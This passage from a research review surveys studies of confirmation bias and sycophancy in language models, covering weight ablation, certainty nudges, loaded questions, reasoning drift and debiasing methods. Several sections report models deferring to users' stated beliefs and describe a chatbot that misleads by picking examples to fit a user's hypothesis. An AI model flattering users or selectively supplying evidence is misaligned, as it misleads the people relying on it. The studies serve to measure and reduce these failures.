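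This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, but approval training could still be a cause, because it can give a model a habit of deferring no matter who is reading.

To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers estimated how much each weight in two small open models contributed to sycophantic answers, then set the top 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on other tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. Sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections therefore seem to share part of their mechanism. The researchers chose weights in a way that protected general question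 answering but not useful corrections, so a more careful choice might separate the two behaviours better.

A low sycophancy score can mean that a model resists suggestions in general, not just the user's. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a reliable source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 may have been more confident in its answers, but half of those answers were wrong.

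### How the user words the belief

The effect of an opinion also depends on how firmly the user puts it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a remark to each question that leaned towards or away from one answer, ranging from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". They tested six models on moral disputes from Reddit, comparisons between two written answers, and debate questions. Their score is

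S = log₁₀ [(share choosing the answer when nudged towards it + τ) / (share choosing it when nudged away + τ)]

where τ is a tiny constant, 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model chose the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it.

Scores were mostly positive and rose with the user's certainty. Commands had the most consistent effect, and questions generally had little. On debates, Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 0.26 to 0.86 as commands became more certain, but only from 0.10 to 0.23 as questions did. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead moved away from the answer the user favoured on debates. When the user's remark was a confident question, it chose "yes" about a ninth as often when nudged towards "yes" as when nudged away from it. An experimenter who saw only that result might think the model was defending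 its own view.

The highest scores are partly an artefact of τ. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition, close to the maximum of 6, which is possible only if it almost never chose the answer when nudged away from it. If it had chosen that answer in just one of 500 questions, its score would have been below 3.

Bhalla and Gligorić treat any response to the user's certainty as a response to social pressure, on the grounds that certainty adds no content. But on at least some topics, people are right more often when they say they are certain than when they say "maybe", so a Bayesian reader would give their certainty a little weight. A model may also treat a command as an instruction about what to answer, and follow it without changing its estimate of what is true.

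A model's own belief can also override the user's, even when the question is only about what the user thinks. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false.

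The models could mostly do the task, but they often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. This also explains the reversal, because a model that finds X false will readily confirm that the user doubts it. Across four common ways of stating a belief, accuracy on false claims was 48%. It rose to 81% when the prompt told the models not to check facts and fell to 37% when the prompt told them to check.

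Nine of the ten models also attended more to the false claim when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Reducing that attention in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, but doing so had little effect in most of the other models. An experimenter who asks a model to summarise the user's position before it weighs evidence should therefore check that the summary is right.

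### Questions that assume an answer

Users often put a belief into a question without stating it. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, rewrote 817 questions about common misconceptions so that they assumed either the truth or a myth. "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" became either "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" or a question that assumed the seeds are harmless. They call the resulting errors confirmation bias, meaning that a model amplifies the assumption in the prompt, whatever the model itself believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models wrote freely and when they chose between two options.

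| Model | Free, neutral | Free, true assumption | Free, false assumption | Choice, neutral | Choice, true assumption | Choice, false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 27.0 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2 | 65.9 | 58.9 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.4 |

When the models wrote free-form answers, a false assumption in the question lowered Phi's and Mistral's scores by 5 to 7 points but did not lower Llama's. The gains from true assumptions mean little, because some of those questions revealed the answer. Rewriting the questions also introduced mistakes. For example, one supposedly true version states that fortune cookies were invented in California, but the dataset's answer is that their exact origin is unknown.

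When the models chose between two options, the question's assumption made almost no difference. Phi's results on this task are hard to interpret because guessing would score 50% and Phi may often have failed to answer with a letter. But Mistral and Llama could apparently still identify the right answer after reading a loaded question, which affected their written answers more than their choices.

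This could be explained without social pressure. In ordinary text, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" usually comes before a list of harms, so a model trained to predict text is likely to produce one. A model under social pressure should also pick the user's side when it has to choose, as the larger models in Shapira and colleagues' study often did when a user stated an answer outright. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different, but it seems that models answer loaded questions by matching their content, whereas deference to the user better explains how they respond to stated opinions.

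One could test this by putting loaded questions to a model before and after approval training. If matching content is responsible, the earlier version should make the same errors, even when the user expresses doubt, as in "My neighbour wants to know why watermelon seeds are harmful, which I doubt". *FramingQA* (2026) kept the facts the same but put the slant in the question, in a separate statement before a neutral question, or in both. It found that nine open models could be accurate on each version but inconsistent across them.

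An assumption in the user's question can outweigh the documents a model is given. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) combined different wordings of health questions with different sets of documents. Models answered correctly most often when the question assumed the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed something false. This order held with one document or several, and a false assumption often outweighed a helpful document. Since questions that assumed the truth also raised accuracy, the models were combining the user's assumption with the documents, not simply ignoring the documents.

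A model can mislead a user without writing anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and a user who treats them as a fair sample. Suppose a user is 50% sure that a food additive causes headaches, and the research is evenly split. The user asks for studies showing that it does, and the model supplies three, each with a result that is twice as likely if the additive causes headaches as if it doesn't. Treating these as a fair sample, the user becomes 89% sure, although the model could have found three such studies whether or not the additive causes headaches.

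### Separating the user's belief from the model's

None of the experiments above varied the user's belief and the model's belief independently while keeping the evidence the same. The health study varied the question and the documents but took the models' beliefs as they were. Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, so the question changed along with the model's belief. Their results suggest that models differ greatly in whether they favour their own answer or the user's, since Opus 5 mostly kept its own and Sonnet 5 mostly took the user's.

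Adding a user's opinion to the invented water filter example could supply the missing experiment. Before the model reads the new laboratory result, the user would say that the filter works or that it doesn't, and explain that they chose their side by tossing a coin. Their opinion would then provide no evidence about the filter, so any shift in the model's judgement towards it would be unjustified.

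The experimenter would calculate the weight on the result as before, using an uninformative report after the same opinion as the baseline. This removes any constant that the opinion adds. One can then split the weight into three parts:

weight = b ± m ± s

The term m is added if the result fits the model's prior and subtracted if it doesn't, and s is added or subtracted according to whether the result fits the user's opinion. A positive m means that the model has confirmation bias, and a positive s means that it favours evidence that fits the user's opinion.

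| Pattern | Fits both | Fits the model's belief only | Fits the user's belief only | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model favours its own belief | more | more | less | less |
| Model favours the user's belief | more | less | more | less |
| Model adds the opinion but weighs evidence fairly | full weight | full weight | full weight | full weight |

For example, if the four weights were 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, then b would be 1, m 0.2 and s 0.1, so the model's belief would matter twice as much as the user's. An experiment in which the user always agreed with the model would yield only the weights 1.3 and 0.7, which are not enough to separate the two influences.

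This version uses a belief that the model picks up from its context. To test trained beliefs, the experimenter could train two copies of a model to hold opposite views of an invented person, as Zahraei and colleagues did. The experimenter would then give both copies the same new evidence, from users who admire the person and from users who don't.

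## What written reasoning and debiasing methods change

A change that reduces a bias offers a clue to its cause. If a model discounts a report that contradicts its belief because it answers before working out what the report implies, writing out its reasoning first should help. But if it discounts the report because it raises objections only to evidence against its belief, more reasoning gives it room for more objections. Researchers can also test possible causes with prompts, extra training and direct changes to the model's activations.

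### How beliefs move while a model reasons

He and colleagues measured their slope in the written reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The slope is positive when a model's beliefs drift towards what it already favoured. Some questions were forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others were opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments. For the rest, the model had to accept or reject papers submitted to a machine-learning conference after reading the abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies. They tested each model with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief.

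The slope was positive in 51 of these 54 settings. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. The average for papers appears to use absolute values, and it falls to about 0.057 if the three negative slopes are kept negative.

These figures describe a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. Suppose a model starts out 70% confident in one opinion and 30% confident in another. With a slope of 0.103, one step widens the 40-point gap to 44 points, and five steps at the same rate would widen it to 65. With the slope for forecasts, five steps would widen it to only 48.

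The critical-thinking instruction told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be very cautious about reinforcing its beliefs. It lowered the average slope only slightly, to 0.072 from 0.075 with no instruction. The instruction to argue only one side raised the average to 0.082, though it also produced all three negative slopes, which were on the paper reviews.

Models may produce a positive slope without bias, by opening cautiously and finishing firmly. He et al. had GPT-4o read each answer step by step and estimate how likely the claim was to be true, rather than asking the models for their beliefs. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one claim and 20% sure of another throughout, but its opening lines are mild enough that GPT-4o gives 75% and 25%. If the last lines express the model's actual confidence, the slope over the whole answer is 0.2, although its beliefs never changed. This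 could also explain the odd result for papers. A model that has to avoid any back-and-forth may state its view at full strength from the first line, which leaves little room to become firmer.

The slope's link with accuracy partly answers this objection. He and colleagues compared the size of the slope with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For forecasts, settings with a slope near zero scored slightly below 0.25, while those with a slope around 0.04 scored above it. If the slope came only from polite openings, there would be no obvious reason for a larger slope to accompany worse forecasts.

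But overconfidence alone could produce both the positive slope and the worse score. If a model's favoured outcomes happen 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 80% scores a worse 0.28. A model that moved from 60% to 80% while reasoning would show both results, even if it weighed each side's arguments correctly and was just too confident at the end. For papers, He and colleagues found no link with accuracy, which they attribute to noise in conference decisions. They also note that they studied only how models reason, not how models respond to outside evidence.

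A model's prior belief could affect which arguments it writes, or how it uses those arguments to pick an answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined both, measuring a model's initial belief by the probabilities it gave when it answered without written reasoning. They found that these beliefs correlated with differences in both, and that some tasks were more vulnerable to this bias than others. Some of this correlation may reflect models that were confident because they knew the answer.

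### Counting and judging

Written reasoning helps with some tasks. It brought three models close to the correct weight on coin flips. Sadhu and colleagues found that it nearly closed one model's gap when the updates followed stated rules. Jhang found that a short written calculation brought models' errors close to the minimum on problems that state a base rate and a test's accuracy.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured separately how well players chose evidence and how well they weighed it. Players pressed four buttons that flashed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the player had to name the odd one out. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from misjudging the results by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from pressing the wrong buttons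 by only 3.0. The model whose text the researchers measured wrote more when choosing a button to press than when giving its final answer, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain the smaller gain, at least in that model.

On other tasks, reasoning can make a bias worse, as it did in 40% of the conditions in which models rated how persuasive an argument was. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the position of an option biased four small models more when they explained their choice before giving it. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3-8B it grew and changed direction. The researchers suggest that the reasoning may rationalise the bias.

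The difference probably comes from how much each written line restricts the next. If a model has written down 12 favourable test results and 9 unfavourable ones, there is only one correct total, whichever side the model prefers. But a model assessing a study can write "the sample was small" or "the design was careful", and both may be true. Its prior belief can influence which one it writes, even if everything it writes is true.

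A model can also treat these sentences as evidence once it has written them. Suppose a model is 75% sure of a claim and so writes three weak arguments for it and one against. If it treats each argument as new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of the side it supports, its odds rise from 3 to 4.3 and its confidence to 81%. A model that starts at 25% and writes one argument for the claim and three against falls to 19%. Neither model has learned anything, because its starting belief determined the mix of arguments. This would produce a positive slope, and a larger one for opinions than for forecasts if models have more freedom in what they write about opinions.

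If this account is right, making a model write equally many arguments for each side should help more than making it write for longer. He and colleagues tested debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides, and their results offer mixed support. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. For papers, all 18 were positive, with an average of 0.14. The researchers still conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall.

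### Choosing what to test

Guiomar and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps less with the search for evidence. Psychologists often study that search with a task that Peter Wason published in 1960. He showed people 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind the numbers by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" and tests only triples like 8, 10, 12 will always hear "yes". Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

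In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to eight models, running three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of eleven setups. Every game began with a triple that fitted four different rules, and the model had 45 turns to state a guess and test a triple. Without further help, success ranged from 6% to 73% across the setups, and models that tested more triples that didn't fit their own guess tended to do better.

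The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first, "think in opposites", was to take one property of the model's last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. The second, "dual goal", was to look for two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so that a triple that didn't fit one rule was an example of the other instead of a failure. In the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the five that didn't, thinking in opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, but the dual goal lowered it to 13%.

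The table shows the models the researchers ran both ways. The ratio is the number of tests that did not fit the model's guess for each test that did.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without reasoning | 6% | 23% | 33% |
| Success with reasoning | 21% | 34% | 41% |
| Success with reasoning and opposites | 36% | 48% | 61% |
| Ratio without reasoning | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
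| Ratio with reasoning | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Ratio with reasoning and opposites | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Reasoning made these models more successful even though they tested their own guesses less severely, presumably because they drew better conclusions from the answers they got, as in the button task. Thinking in opposites then improved both their success and their tests, but the better tests may not explain all of the gain in success. In another model, QwQ-32B, success rose from 50% to 59% while the ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. A game also counted as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, so an instruction that led a model to vary its guesses could have raised its success rate without improving its tests.

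A low ratio isn't always a fault. As Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987, a test that fits your guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. If you guess "all odd" and the rule is "all odd and increasing", trying 9, 5, 1 will expose the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this, but their hidden rules were mostly broad, which makes tests that don't fit the guess more useful. In the button task, the best strategy is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one out.

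Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on the tests the models had proposed when told to think in opposites, then removed the instruction. The models kept much of the improvement. They also got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, though not as much as when they were given the instruction directly. When the researchers told the 8-billion-parameter model that its answer to a competition maths problem was wrong and let it retry up to five times, it solved 18 of the 30 problems in one set (60%), compared with 10 (33%) before training. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were small enough to be due to chance.

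This is the best evidence that training can reduce a form of confirmation bias across tasks, but it concerns how models choose evidence. A model could learn to test its guesses rigorously and still give too little weight to a contrary document that a user provides.

### Asking a model to doubt itself

Hills (2025) followed a model's answers with the question in the paper's title, *Could you be wrong*. When asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less or are less satisfied when they have more options, GPT-4o explained it and described the evidence for it. After the follow-up question, it mentioned the controversy over whether the effect is real. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. In another example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about what would make a disorder of an invented organ more common. It didn't point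 out that the disorder seemed to be fictional until it was asked the follow-up question.

Hills argues that models have learned many counterarguments that they don't produce unless prompted, and that they can evaluate a thought only once it is in the text. On this view, models fail to bring up contrary evidence rather than discounting it. He ran each example more than ten times with similar results, but did not measure how often the question improves an answer. He also chose examples in which the first answer had a known flaw, so a model that backs down whenever it is questioned would do just as well on them. A proper test needs to include questions that the model answered correctly the first time.

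Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. Telling a model to be critical of its opinions hardly changed the slope in He and colleagues' study, but telling a model how to construct its next test clearly helped in the number task. This fits human studies cited by Dorst, in which a general instruction to be accurate did not help.

Even specific requests can make answers worse. Jhang asked models for several candidate answers to Bayesian problems, with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Whether Jhang then used the weights when averaging the candidates made almost no difference, so the request itself made the candidates worse.

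The effect of a debiasing prompt also depends on the bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three models on several groups of biases. Without a debiasing prompt, the models picked the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% by chance. Debiasing prompts raised a score for ignoring the order of options by 40.5 points, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on problems involving anchoring and similar errors of judgement. A model can easily follow an instruction to ignore the order of options, but it is harder to specify what it should do differently to avoid an error of judgement.

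### Training on a Bayesian reasoner's guesses

Another approach is to train models on examples of good updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a five-round game. In each round, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, length, stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each. Most models without this training hardly improved after the first round. Prompting them to reason step by step did not meaningfully help, and neither did extending the game to 30 rounds.

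The researchers trained one copy of each model on the flights that users actually preferred, and another on the recommendations, including the wrong ones, of a program that follows Bayes' rule exactly. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. Guessing would score 33%, and the Bayesian program scores 81%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
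| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses works better than training on correct answers, even though the guesses are often wrong. In the early rounds, the correct answer depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so a model trained on it has to learn from something it could not have known. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far. The benefit carried over to hotels, where Gemma scored 66% after training on Bayesian guesses about flights and 53% after training on correct answers. When shopping for real products, it scored 73% after training on the guesses and 61% after training on correct answers.

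Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, found that the version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers 69%. The researchers then used probes to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its activations, and put that estimate into the program's decision formula. This raised agreement to only 86% for the first version, but to 78% for the second. The activations of the model trained on correct answers apparently contained more information about the user than the model used in its recommendations.

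When the researchers inserted a different belief about the user into the activations, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations mostly changed when they should have, while the other model did little better than chance. A model can therefore encode evidence internally without using it in its answers, and a researcher who saw only those answers could think the model had discounted the evidence.

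Bayesian teaching corrects a general failure to accumulate evidence, but nobody has shown that it corrects a preference for one side's evidence. The program starts with no assumptions about what the user prefers, so the examples contain no strong belief for the evidence to contradict. The task could still provide a test, because untrained models have assumptions about travellers. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* mentions the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option. If a model learned more slowly from users who prefer expensive flights than from users who prefer cheap ones, even after allowing for its prior, it would be giving more weight to evidence that fits its beliefs. Researchers could then check whether the training removes this bias.

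### Training for stable answers

A model's beliefs can shift even when it receives no evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Under Bayes' rule they should not have drifted, because the model's own guesses gave it no new information about the world.

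Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. The researchers also trained the model to make its early probabilities match the ones it would settle on later. Together, the two methods kept accuracy about the same as asking once and usually brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, the average gap between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.07. But with only one sampled answer in the prompt, the gap on a set of science questions rose from 0.13 to 0.19.

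Kim and colleagues point out that stable beliefs need not be accurate or well calibrated. A model that always repeated its first mistake would have perfectly stable beliefs. Their training may make a model's beliefs less likely to shift through its own reasoning, which could reduce He and colleagues' slope. But the training includes no contrary evidence, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to it.

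### Changing the activations directly

Steering changes a model while it runs, without any training. In *CogBias*, the researchers compared activations after prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with activations after matching prompts that discouraged it. The average difference gives a direction v, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activations h:

new h = h − α · v

where α sets the strength. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Llama performed about as well as before on 25 other tests, but steering against errors of judgement cost Qwen 19 percentage points.

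Subtracting a direction can reduce a bias even if the direction doesn't represent that bias. In the controls, subtracting random directions also reduced the biases, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Many kinds of disturbance may disrupt whatever process produced the biased answer.

The researchers did not test confirmation bias. Tests of steering against it should separately measure how much weight the model gives to supporting evidence and to opposing evidence, because steering that made the model respond less to everything it read would also shrink the difference between those weights.
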